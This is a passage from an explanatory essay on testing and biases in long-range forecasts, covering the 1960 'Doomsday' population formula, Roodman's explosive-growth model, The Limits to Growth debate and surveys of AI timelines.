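At 10 and 25 years, the partial-return and flexible models were reasonably well calibrated for series that return to an average, as was the random walk for series that wander. Lunsford and West found no well-calibrated model at 50 years. Hit rates also varied widely around their medians. At 25 years, the random walk's median hit rate on wandering series was 72 percent, but the middle half of the individual rates ran from 39 to 84 percent. Lunsford and West accepted the model at that horizon partly because it did well on a second check, which tested the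 whole forecast distribution.

A model can always catch more outcomes by giving wider ranges. On the series that return to an average, the random walk's 25-year intervals were typically 14 times as wide as the constant-average model's, which is why it caught 98 percent. To allow for this, Lunsford and West also used the Winkler score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width of the interval. For a 68 percent interval it is

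$$W=(\text{upper limit}-\text{lower limit})+\frac{2}{0.32}\times(\text{distance by which the outcome missed}),$$

where the last term is zero if the outcome falls inside and a lower score is better. The random walk's scores on those series were about five times worse than the constant-average model's. The partial-return model scored about the same as the constant average, so its better calibration came at no cost on this measure.

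This is good evidence that some 25-year forecasts can have realistic ranges, but it is weaker than it looks from the 136 series tested. For economic growth in each country there were 78 forecasts at 25 years, of which at most four did not overlap. At 50 years, at most two did not overlap. A correct 68 percent interval tested on two outcomes will contain both 46 percent of the time, one 44 percent of the time and neither 10 percent of the time. Hit rates at 50 years would therefore vary widely between series even if a model were exactly right, so the poor results there are partly a sign that there are too few data to judge the model. Adding countries helps only so much, because the same wars and depressions affected most of them.

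A forecaster also has to know which kind of series she has, because the partial-return model catches only 40 percent of 25-year outcomes when she uses it on series that wander. The difference isn't always clear from the data. Lunsford and West put population growth in the first group and real exchange rates in the second, even though the two had the same median score on one of their two measures of persistence and similar scores on the other.

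### An equation that sent population to infinity

The models in that test forecast something close to the historical average or the latest value. A model of accelerating growth is harder to test because its most important predictions are about conditions that have never occurred. In a famous example, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* (1960) that world population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

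Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets more crowded, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people might be different. They communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming its environment and might grow faster. If $N$ is the number of people, their equation for the growth rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt}=a_0N^{1/k},$$

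where $a_0$ and $k$ are constants. An ordinary exponential has a fixed growth rate. Here the growth rate rises with $N$, which makes $N$ rise faster, which raises the growth rate again. Solving the equation gives

$$N=\frac{K}{(t_0-t)^k}.$$

$K$ is another constant, and $t_0$ is the date at which the denominator reaches zero and population becomes infinite. Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to 1958, and found the values that fit best:

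$$N=\frac{1.79\times10^{11}}{(2026.87-t)^{0.99}}$$

The typical error was about 7 percent. Since the exponent, 0.99, is nearly 1, population is roughly inversely proportional to the time remaining, and it doubles whenever that time halves. The date of 13 November comes from the decimals, because it falls 0.87 of the way through 2026. The exact day was presumably a joke, since the estimate had a margin of 5.5 years either way.

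The next table compares the formula's predictions for the middle of each year with United Nations figures, rounded to the nearest billion (the UN figure for 2026 is a projection). The third column is a benchmark that starts from the formula's population and growth rate in 1960, 2.8 billion and 1.5 percent a year, and keeps that growth rate fixed.

| Year | Doomsday formula (billions) | Steady 1.5% growth (billions) | Actual (billions) |
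|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 6 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 6.9 | 8 |
| 2026 | 479 | 7.5 | 8 |

For decades the formula did well, and if anything its figures were too low. Keyfitz (1977), in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, wrote that world population was "now passing the 4 billion mark," which was ahead of the formula. The journal *Science*, which had published the original paper, returned to it several times over the next three decades. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). According to Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and the predicted doomsday. By 2020 the formula's figure was too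 high by more than 20 billion people.

### Why decades of success proved so little

The doomsday formula and the steady-growth benchmark differed by only about 3 percent in 1975, less than half of the formula's typical error on past data, so any outcome close to one forecast was also close to the other. The formula was closer to the truth in 1975 and 1987, and the two were about equally far off in 2000. An analyst who compared them fairly at any time in the first 27 years would have picked the formula. The two forecasts diverge sharply only in the last few years before doomsday, and the early outcomes contained almost no information about those years.

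Von Foerster and colleagues thought their extrapolation was safe because they had two thousand years of data and were going only 4 percent beyond them. But in that short period, their curve rose from under 3 billion people to infinity. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date of doomsday, when the curve reaches infinity, to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They measured these errors against their own 1960 estimate of the date, so the comparison shows that earlier data gave similar curves but could not show that population would follow the curve to the end.

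A better test was available long before 2026. The formula also predicts a growth rate, equal to 0.99 divided by the number of years left. That gives 1.7 percent for 1968, 2.1 percent for about 1980, 3.8 percent for 2000 and more than 15 percent for 2020. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, notes that actual growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since fallen by half. From about 1980, the formula predicted faster growth than the world had ever had, while actual growth was past its peak. Population stayed ahead of schedule for years afterwards only because of the lead it had built up earlier, so the formula still looked successful to anyone who checked only the number of people. Checking the growth rate could have shown that the mechanism had stopped working.

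Someone who wants to keep the equation can refit it. If $k$ is exactly 1, then $1/N$ falls in a straight line and reaches zero at doomsday, so two population figures are enough to give a date. With the rounded figures in the table, the line through 1975 and 1987 reaches zero in 2035, the line through 1987 and 2000 in 2065, and the line through 2000 and 2020 in 2080. The rounding makes these dates rough, but doomsday clearly moves later as new data come in. A model that anyone can refit like this never has to fail, so a tester should judge it by the first date.

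More careful fits of the equation have given different results. Willms added the data since 1960, concluded that they no longer support the model, and proposed curves with five free parameters that level off. Yakovenko (2025), in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, found that population since 1700 does fit this form and that the fitted curve reaches infinity in 2030, close to the original date. But the data fall away from the curve in this century, and the function he fits to that change peaks in 2030. Slightly different equations fitted to the same history therefore predict either an infinite population in 2030 or one that is about to shrink.

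### The same form of equation for world output

Population growth slowed, but total economic output has slowed much less. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, therefore applied a similar equation to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His data run from 10,000 BCE to 2019. If $y$ is output, the core of the model is

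$$\frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt}=s\,y^{B}+\delta,$$

where $s$ reflects how much output people reinvest and $\delta$ allows for steady decay or growth from other causes. $B$ is the scale effect, which measures how strongly the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. If $B$ is zero, growth is exponential. If it is above zero, and the economy is large enough to outrun any decay, output reaches infinity at a finite date. The 1960 population equation has the same form, with $B=1/k$, or about 1. Roodman's estimate for output is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. This means that the $sy^B$ part of the growth rate rises by 46 percent each time output doubles.

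Roodman's main innovation is to add random shocks at every moment, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects all later growth. The model then gives a range of possible histories. In twenty simulations starting from 10,000 BCE, one economy exploded, meaning its output became infinite, by 3000 BCE, and others still had not by 5000 CE. Roodman had hoped that the randomness would make an explosion possible but not certain. But when he started the simulations from actual output in 2019, an explosion was practically certain, with a median year of 2047 and a 95 percent range of 16 years either way.

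Roodman reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard growth models imply, though he does not believe that output will become infinite. The economy might grow explosively, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse.

### What the goodness-of-fit check tests

Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's simulated histories. This is in-sample fit, because Roodman had fit the model to the actual history.

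He also ran a stricter check, a backtest with a moving origin. For each date from 1600 on, he fit the model only to earlier data, simulated thousands of paths forward from the previous observation, and recorded the percentile at which actual output fell. If the model is right, the percentiles should show no pattern over time and be spread evenly from 0 to 100, so about one in ten should be above 90.

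Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations that started in 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though by then the model had been fit to the start of the industrial revolution. The last four percentiles, all since 1990, were low. With only 14 percentiles, three or more would exceed the 90th by chance about 16 percent of the time. The stronger evidence against the model is that the three high percentiles are consecutive, as are the four low ones. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model implies.

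This check covers steps of up to 120 years, at growth rates of a few percent a year or less. No observation comes from an economy growing at 30 or 100 percent a year, as the model's economy would be shortly before its explosion. So even a perfect set of percentiles would have left that part of the curve untested, just as the population counts of 1975 and 1987 left that part of the doomsday formula's curve untested.

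The explosion date also depends on which data go into the fit. Roodman reports several versions:

| Data used | Median explosion year |
|---|---|
| Preferred version: output since 10,000 BCE | 2047 |
| Oldest figures cut by almost two-thirds, later ones by less | 2050 |
| Oldest figures multiplied by 2.7, later ones by less | 2043 |
| Three estimates from before 10,000 BCE added | 2041 |
| The same, with yearly instead of ten-yearly data after 1950 | 2060 |
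| Preferred version, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
| An alternative series by the economist Brad De Long, stopping in 2000 | 2022 |
| World population instead of output | 2175 |

The sixth row is the clearest example. An analyst who used Roodman's method on data up to 2000 would have put the median explosion in 2031. Nineteen more years of data pushed that date 16 years later, so it was only three years closer. One of the dates in the table has already passed.

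### Are the ancient data good enough?

Ben Garfinkel is the main critic of this line of work. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* he finds very little evidence in economic history that growth accelerates with the size of the economy. He has two main objections.

One reason is that most figures for the distant past are extremely unreliable. Much of the research relies on a population series that the economist Michael Kremer assembled in 1993, and Garfinkel traces its values between 10,000 BCE and 400 BCE to a single source. Roodman uses the same historical atlas as Kremer for ancient population, and he says published estimates of early population are not independent, because authors have copied and adjusted each other's figures. McEvedy and Jones, who wrote the atlas, said they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." For output per person, Roodman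 assumes $400 a year in 10,000 BCE and has almost no estimates before 1500, so he fills the gaps by assuming income grew in step with population.

Garfinkel also objects to the form of the equation. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but this could have been a one-time transition from slow to fast growth. He considers that at least as consistent with the evidence as a single law of acceleration over ten thousand years. When he fit a similar equation to population data ending in 1700, he could not rule out a scale effect of zero, which would mean ordinary exponential growth. The difference matters because a one-time transition gives no reason to expect another.

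Roodman had partly anticipated the first objection by raising and lowering the ancient figures, as in the table above, and the date hardly changed. But that test changes all the ancient figures in the same direction, so it can't show what would happen if their pattern over time were wrong, which is Garfinkel's concern.

Roodman partly conceded the second objection. He agreed that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, which his own check also suggests, but said that a history of episodes doesn't rule out another one. The economist Robin Hanson had modeled the past as a series of exponential growth eras and extrapolated to a new era in which output doubles in days. Roodman also argued that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the scale effect is 1, when any value above 0 leads to infinity. He defended using an explicit statistical model because without one nobody can say how poorly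 a theory must fit the data before it counts as wrong. But he admitted that the data are so poor that the mathematics may add little to an informal argument.

Garfinkel's argument about the evidence is stronger. If data up to 1700 are compatible with a scale effect of zero, most of the support for acceleration comes from the industrial revolution, which happened once. Ten thousand years of figures are then closer to a single observation. Roodman is right that this doesn't make another acceleration unlikely, but the historical record gives little guidance either way. The narrow range around 2047 reflects the choice of equation far more than the data.

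The equation at least makes predictions that people can check before 2047. The smooth version of Roodman's curve has world output reaching $500 trillion in 2037, compared with an actual $74 trillion in 2019 (in 1990 dollars). That would take average growth of about 11 percent a year, whereas output grew by less than 4 percent a year between 2000 and 2019. If growth is still that low in the early 2030s, people will have as much reason to doubt the 2047 date as they had to doubt the population formula in the 1980s.

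## How do a forecaster's biases enter a model, and when does the model amplify them?

Roodman chose an equation, a starting date and figures for ancient output before his computer calculated anything, and those choices strongly influenced the result, the year 2047. Every model contains choices like these. They are biased if they consistently push the forecast in one direction, perhaps because of what the forecaster hopes for or what her colleagues believe. She can introduce this bias without being dishonest or even noticing it.

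The common complaint that models amplify such biases can refer to three different problems, each with its own remedy. The model's arithmetic can turn a small bias into a large one, the forecaster can adjust the model until its output matches her opinion, or people can trust her opinion more when it is presented as a model's output. In some models, the arithmetic makes errors smaller.

### Where judgment enters

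Suppose an analyst wants to forecast when fusion power will supply a tenth of the world's electricity. She has to make at least six kinds of choices.

| Choice | In the fusion forecast |
|---|---|
| What exactly to predict | A tenth of all electricity, or a tenth of the output of new power plants |
| Which data to use | Experiments since 1960, or only those since private investors arrived |
| What form the equation takes | Steady exponential improvement, or a curve that levels off |
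| Values for which there are no data | The cost of the hundredth plant, when nobody has built the first |
| How to weight conflicting results | One method gives 2055 and another gives 2090 |
| When to stop adjusting | After the first run, or once the answer looks reasonable |

A retailer who forecasts next week's sales makes the same kinds of choices, but she soon finds out how they turned out. Suppose her forecasts are too high on average by half the size of their typical random error. This will be hard to see in the first few weeks, but after 16 outcomes the average error will be about twice its standard error. She can then lower her forecasts or look for the choice that caused the problem. (The bias also has to be stable for a correction to help, as Eva and Winkler found with professional forecasters.)

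The fusion analyst has no outcomes to test her forecast against. She can check her arithmetic, see whether the model fits the past and ask colleagues if the result seems reasonable. But past data often can't distinguish between curves that separate only later, and her colleagues may share her views. Until there are outcomes to correct her sense of what is plausible, she uses it to choose which results to keep.

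### Errors that multiply

Suppose incomes will grow 2 percent a year and a forecaster assumes 3 percent. After one year her figure is only 1 percent too high. The ratio of her forecast to the truth after $T$ years is

$$\left(\frac{1.03}{1.02}\right)^T,$$

which is 1.6 after 50 years and 2.7 after 100. The data may not tell her which rate is right, since average growth can easily differ by a percentage point from one period to another.

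Models that multiply many inputs have a similar problem. If a model multiplies ten numbers and each is 20 percent too high, the result is too high by a factor of $1.2^{10}\approx 6.2$. But if the errors are independent, and each input is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of 1.2, many of the errors cancel. The result is then typically too high or too low by a factor of about $1.2^{\sqrt{10}}\approx 1.8$.

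The factor of 6.2 requires all the errors to be in the same direction, which is likely when one person chooses all ten inputs with one picture of the future in mind. If each input is only 6 percent too high, the result is still too high by a factor of 1.8, about the same as the error from independent errors of 20 percent. A reviewer who checked the inputs one at a time would probably accept them all.

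Averaging is much safer than multiplying. If the model averaged ten similar numbers instead, overestimating each by 20 percent would make the result 20 percent too high, and independent errors of 20 percent would typically leave it only about 6 percent off.

### When a model shrinks an error

Some calculations turn a large mistake into a small one. Suppose some quantity grows by a factor of $g$ each year, and an event will happen once it has grown by a factor of $L$. The wait is

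$$T=\frac{\ln L}{\ln g}.$$

If the quantity grows fivefold a year and has to grow a millionfold, that will take 8.6 years. The table shows how the answer changes when the forecaster gets either the growth rate or the required growth wrong.

| Growth per year | Growth required | Years until the event |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 1 million | 8.6 |
| Fivefold | 10 million | 10.0 |
| Threefold | 1 million | 12.6 |
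| Twofold | 1 million | 19.9 |

If a quantity grows fivefold a year, a tenfold mistake about the level required for an event moves the forecast date by only 1.4 years, however far away the event is. A mistake about the growth rate moves the date more when the event is further away. Threefold growth instead of fivefold would delay the event by 4 years if the quantity had to grow a millionfold, and by 8 years if it had to grow a trillionfold.

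A critic who finds a wild guess in a model should therefore first check how much the answer changes when the guess does. This matters for models of AI timelines, some of which include very uncertain guesses about the computing power required. But the error from a bad guess shrinks only if growth continues. If growth stops early, the event may never happen, so the forecaster's assumption about whether growth will continue may deserve more attention than any of her numbers.

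### Adjusting until the answer looks right

Suppose the fusion analyst's model starts from a date of 2060 and involves eight choices, each with two reasonable options, one that moves the date four years earlier and one that moves it four years later. There are 256 versions of the model, with dates from 2028 to 2092. If she expects fusion in the mid-2040s, 28 of these versions give 2044. A rival who expects it in the mid-2070s has 28 versions that give 2076. Each could publish a model that confirms what they already thought, and defend all eight choices.

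They don't have to search through the versions on purpose. If a run gives 2080, the first analyst may suspect a mistake, look for one and find an assumption she thinks she should change. If it gives 2045, she has no reason to look. Over several rounds she corrects the mistakes that make the date too late and leaves the ones that make it too early.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken describe a related problem in ordinary research in *The garden of forking paths* (2013). Even if a researcher performs only one analysis, her choices may depend on the data, so with different data she would have made different ones. *Questions about too good to be true* (Gelman, 2014) applies this to a study of whether women's fertility affects the colors they wear. The researchers had to decide which women to include, which groups to compare and which colors to count. Their analysis fit their general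 hypothesis, but so would many others, and they had not committed to one before seeing the data.

This is harder to correct than a deliberate search through many models. The remedies described earlier can adjust for a deliberate search if the analyst lists every model she tried, but here the list would have to include analyses she would have run if the data had looked different. Committing to a method in advance works for an experiment but less well for a long-range model, because the forecaster usually knows the history already.

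### The same data, many answers

Several projects have given the same data to many analysts to measure how much their choices affect results. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues, 2022) reports on 73 teams that tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams ran 1,253 models and reached widely different estimates and conclusions. The organizers classified every decision they could identify in each team's work, but more than 95 percent of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained. Researchers' expertise and prior beliefs barely predicted their results.

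That would make the differences mostly noise, with little bias. But Borjas and Breznau (2024), in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, reanalyzed the same experiment and found that teams who favored immigration tended to report more positive effects, and teams who opposed it more negative ones. Researchers have therefore used the same data to reach different conclusions about whether analysts' beliefs affected their results.

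In a larger project, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five researchers reanalyze the data for each. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74 percent reached the original conclusion, 24 percent found no effect or an unclear one, and 2 percent found the opposite. Effect sizes matched much less often, with only 34 percent of the new estimates within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no more likely to agree with the original.

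The new estimates tended to be smaller than the originals, with an average effect of 0.49 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 in the original studies. If the choices had been pure noise, the new estimates should have been larger about as often as they were smaller. Aczel and colleagues note that the original authors may have leaned toward large effects, the reanalysts toward small ones, or both.

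These analysts were all given the same question and data, whereas the fusion analyst would have to choose both herself, so forecasts of fusion by 73 teams would probably vary even more.

### A guess that comes back as a result

Suppose the fusion analyst privately puts the chance of success by 2050 at about 40 percent. She fills her model with guesses that fit this view, and the program prints 41.7 percent. She has learned that her guesses are consistent with each other, which is useful, but she has no new evidence about fusion.

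A reader may treat the model's number as a second opinion. Suppose he starts at 10 percent and reasonably counts the analyst's opinion as evidence of 3 to 1 in favor, which takes him to 25 percent. If he then counts the model's number as another 3 to 1, he reaches 50 percent by counting the same opinion twice.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people trust computers more than they trust other people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than a person. Nobody can yet see the mistakes in a forecast for 2050, so this distrust has little chance to develop.

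### Malthus in, Malthus out

All three complaints came up in the dispute over *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which forecast that the world economy would collapse in the 21st century if growth continued as before. The Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials, commissioned the study from Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The book sold more than 10 million copies.

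The team used a computer model called World3, in which population, farming, industry, natural resources and pollution affect each other from 1900 to 2100. In the "standard run," the relationships stay as they were between 1900 and 1970. The economy grows into the early 21st century, then collapses around mid-century as resources run short and pollution builds up. With twice the resources, the economy still collapses, but because of pollution. The "comprehensive technology" run collapses later, and the "stabilized world" run, in which people limit births and industrial output, does not collapse.

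American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) shows how many judgments went into World3. The model has about 150 equations and more than 400 constants, starting values and table entries, and the team did not statistically analyze the errors in them. For example, the team had to choose whether to add or multiply the effects of health services, food, pollution and crowding on life expectancy. With addition, a complete loss of health services would remove only their contribution to the total, whereas with multiplication it would reduce life expectancy to zero. The team chose multiplication but kept the result between 20 and 80 years.

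Reviewers were hostile to *The Limits to Growth* from the start. Purvis, in a history of the book's reception with the same title, writes that economists in the *New York Times* compared it to the old rule of computing, "Garbage In, Garbage Out." The full technical report did not come out until two years after the book, and Purvis thinks the first reactions owed more to prejudice than to a close look at the model.

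The most detailed criticism came from 13 researchers at the University of Sussex, whose 1973 book became known as *Models of Doom*. According to *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* (MacNeil, 2025), the Sussex researchers objected that the MIT team had little evidence for many of the relationships in the model and had left out how people respond to shortages and pollution. When the Sussex researchers added continuing technical progress throughout the model, the predicted catastrophes receded indefinitely.

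Christopher Freeman, one of the Sussex group, and his colleague Julien made the charge in the title of their article, *Malthus in, Malthus out?* (Julien and Freeman, 1974). Thomas Malthus had argued around 1800 that population tends to outgrow its food supply. The critics thought the MIT team had built his conclusion into the model's assumptions and then got it back as a result.

In 1973, the economist William Nordhaus mainly criticized an earlier model by Jay Forrester, who had invented the method behind World3. Nordhaus objected that the model's population growth rose with affluence, while in reality it is lower in richer countries. He also thought that without an accurate model, the main result was "a spurious and misleading precision." Forrester and his colleagues replied that Nordhaus had compared a single link in the model with data that reflected all the links together.

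The MIT team defended *The Limits to Growth* against the Sussex group by arguing that a model need not be perfect, because governments make long-term decisions every day and need the best model available. The team also turned the charge around, saying that the Sussex researchers got exponential growth out of the model because they had put exponentially improving technology into it. MacNeil, who is openly critical of the Sussex side, adds that the Sussex researchers demanded precise data from MIT while taking technical progress on faith.

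### What decided whether the world collapsed

A simplified version of the resource problem shows where the two sides differed. The team began with resources that would last 250 years at the rate of use in 1970. If use grows at a rate $g$ and $R$ is the number of years the stock would last without growth, the stock runs out after

$$T=\frac{\ln(1+gR)}{g}$$

years. "Efficiency" in the next table means the amount of output people get from each unit of resources.

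| Assumption | Years until the stock runs out |
|---|---|
| Use stays constant | 250 |
| Use grows 4% a year | 60 |
| Use grows 4%, with ten times the stock | 115 |
| Demand grows 4%, efficiency improves 2% a year | 90 |
| Demand grows 4%, efficiency improves 5% a year | Never |

The third row supports the MIT team. Even if the stock were ten times larger than they had guessed, it would last only another 55 years. One-time improvements don't help much more. In the comprehensive technology run, the team cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter of its 1970 level, but 4 percent annual growth in output would cancel that cut in about 35 years.

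The last row supports the Sussex group. If efficiency keeps improving faster than demand grows, use falls every year and the stock never runs out. So the dispute was mainly about how fast technology would improve and for how long, and neither side had data that could settle this for the next century. The reruns showed that the collapse depended on the assumption about technology, but they couldn't show that the more optimistic assumption was right.

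Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* describes several studies in which modest changes to World3's parameters altered its path considerably. When Turner later repeated those runs, he found the same sensitivity, but the changes did not prevent growth followed by collapse. The general shape of the model's path was therefore more robust than its dates and quantities. Since the team had built in the feedbacks that produce that shape, its robustness is stronger evidence about the equations than about the world. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* makes a similar point about the choice of scenarios, in which only coordinated control of population, capital and pollution prevented a collapse.

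*The Limits to Growth* warned that its graphs were not exact predictions for any particular year, but it also said the limits would arrive within a century if trends continued. Forrester used his own work to advise a congressional committee to cut investment in industry and food production to slow population growth. Few people would accept this advice from someone who had merely said he was worried. *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (Allen, 1975) concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated how suitable their model was for guiding policy.

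### What later data could and couldn't settle

Because the MIT team had fit World3 to data up to 1970, only later data could test it. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) tested three of the 1972 scenarios against data for 1970–2000 and found that the standard run matched best overall. The standard run's food per person in 2000 was within about 5 percent of the actual figure, and its industrial output per person was within 15 percent. *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014) reached the same conclusion with newer data.

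The results also contradict the common claim that the book predicted collapse by 2000. Turner found this mistake in many places, including a United Nations report.

Some of the agreement was lucky. World population closely followed the standard run, but birth and death rates both fell faster than in the model, and the two errors canceled. Turner also accepts that his comparison tested the scenarios as much as the model, because a mismatch could simply mean that people had not behaved as a scenario assumed.

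Herrington repeated the exercise with data available in 2019 and the 2004 version of the model, which the team had adjusted using data up to 1990. She compared ten variables with four scenarios and counted how often each scenario fit best, counting a tie for every scenario involved. The middle columns show how far the model was from the data in the latest year, with a minus sign where the model was too low.

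| Scenario | What happens later | Population | Food per person | Closest fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Collapse from lack of resources | −6% | −15% | 4 |
| Standard run with twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | −5% | −14% | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Moderate decline | −5% | −12% | 7 |
| Stabilized world | No collapse | −11% | −10% | 3 |

This time the original standard run was not one of the two best. Nebel (2023) suggests in *Recalibration of limits to growth* that the difference from Turner's result may come partly from differences in the version of the model and in how it was compared with the data.

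The scenario with the largest number of closest fits ends in a moderate decline and the runner-up in a collapse, but the two hardly differed before 2020. Herrington warns that another year or two of data could change some of these counts. Still, in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), she calls the close match with all four scenarios a testament to World3's accuracy and doubts that any other model has forecast so well over several decades.

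The match is decent evidence that the model described a growing world fairly well, but it is not evidence for a collapse, because a scenario without one fit nearly as well. Neither study compared World3 with a simple extrapolation of earlier trends, which might also have matched data from a period of steady growth. Von Foerster's population formula had the same problem. Growth stops by around 2030 in both of Herrington's best-fitting scenarios, so data from the next few years may be a stronger test of World3 than data from the previous fifty.

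### Do predictions of AI show bias?

World3's critics inferred its authors' bias from the model. Researchers have also looked for bias directly in people's predictions of AI.

A popular theory holds that people predict exciting technologies will arrive just before they are likely to die. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on a collection of past predictions of human-level AI by estimating how long each person could expect to live. The predicted dates did not cluster shortly before the ends of those lifespans, as they should have if the theory were right. This doesn't rule out wishful thinking, because someone who wants AI soon might pick an early date without thinking about death. But it is a good reason not to dismiss a forecast just because one can imagine a motive for it.

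The wording of the question has a much clearer effect. In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, one question asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another asked the same about every *occupation*. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. These were 13 and 48 years earlier than the medians from the previous year.

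An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap between forecasts for the two partly by the time the economy takes to adopt new technology, but the questionnaire's instructions were to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption. More likely, "every occupation" brought different pictures to mind. Even with a single definition, the answer can shift by 10 to 15 years depending on whether people are asked for the year by which AI has a given chance of arriving or for the chance that it arrives by a given year.

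A modeler who wants to use expert opinion can therefore enter either 2047 or 2116 and cite the same survey. Building the rest of the model carefully will not remove the 69-year difference.

### Why write the model down?

A forecaster without a model still has biases. She makes the same choices about definitions, evidence and weights, but in her head, where nobody else can check them.

Simple models have often predicted more accurately than people where researchers have been able to compare the two. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared simple formulas with clinicians or other professionals in predicting outcomes such as success in training or a return to crime. The formulas were at least as accurate in nearly all of the studies.

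In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes showed how crude a formula could be. In one example, judges predicted graduate students' grades from ten pieces of information about each student. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual grades, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Correlation with grades |
|---|---|
| Average judge | 0.33 |
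| A formula that imitates the judge | 0.50 |
| A formula with random weights in the right direction | 0.51 |
| A formula with equal weights | 0.60 |

The formula in the second row is the most relevant to bias. It uses only the weights a judge implicitly gave to each piece of information, including any biased ones, but it predicts better than the judge because people apply their own rules inconsistently from case to case and the formula does not.

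These results don't necessarily apply to models of 2050. Researchers knew which information was useful because they had the outcomes for many students or patients. The formulas that did best also added their inputs, so errors tended to average out, whereas many long-range models multiply their inputs or let errors compound for decades. A formula that imitates a biased forecaster will be more consistent than she is but will keep her bias.

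The other defense of models, that people can inspect their explicit assumptions, doesn't depend on outcomes. The Meadowses gave the Sussex group their technical reports, so the critics could find the assumption behind the collapse, change it and see what happened. Forty years later, the *American Scientist* writer translated the whole program line by line so that anyone could run it in a web browser. If the MIT team had only announced that they expected a collapse, their critics could have disagreed but would have had no model to rerun.

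Modelers usually publish only the final version, though, which may be one of 256. The fusion analyst could partly address this by publishing the dates from all the versions she considered reasonable. She could also ask the rival who expects fusion in the 2070s to choose the inputs and run the model again. If the date moves from 2044 to 2050, their disagreement about the inputs has little effect on the forecast, and a critic should look at the equations they share. If it moves to 2076, the forecasts mostly reflect what each of them already believed.

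## What happened when old long-range forecasts came due?

The fusion analyst has to wait decades for her outcome, but many older long-range forecasts have already come due. Luke Muehlhauser looked into them for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know how far to rely on such forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reported that he had learned little of value from past forecasts of ten years or more, because in most cases he couldn't tell how well the forecasters had done.

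### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Many of the forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate they had to be. Another from the same year was that there would be a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. This could describe the early internet or the internet of decades later, depending on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions. Other forecasts are clear enough to check. One from 1972 was that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370.

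Even a precise forecast can be hard to check without matching data. One 1967 forecast was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older in 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources whose figures differed substantially, and one source counted only people aged 15 and older.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Getting half of her predictions right is a poor result for a forecaster who was 90 percent sure of each, but a good one if she was 50 percent sure. There was usually no benchmark either, so a grader couldn't tell hard predictions from easy ones. Few forecasters had much reason to try to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most famous long-range studies ever went back to check the forecasts.

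Finally, he worried that a good record on well-defined questions about elections or borders might be weak evidence about the accuracy of Open Philanthropy's own forecasts. Its staff wrote those quickly, often in vague terms and sometimes about unprecedented events. He concluded that the organization should keep making numerical long-range forecasts so that it could eventually learn from its own record.

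### Three graded collections

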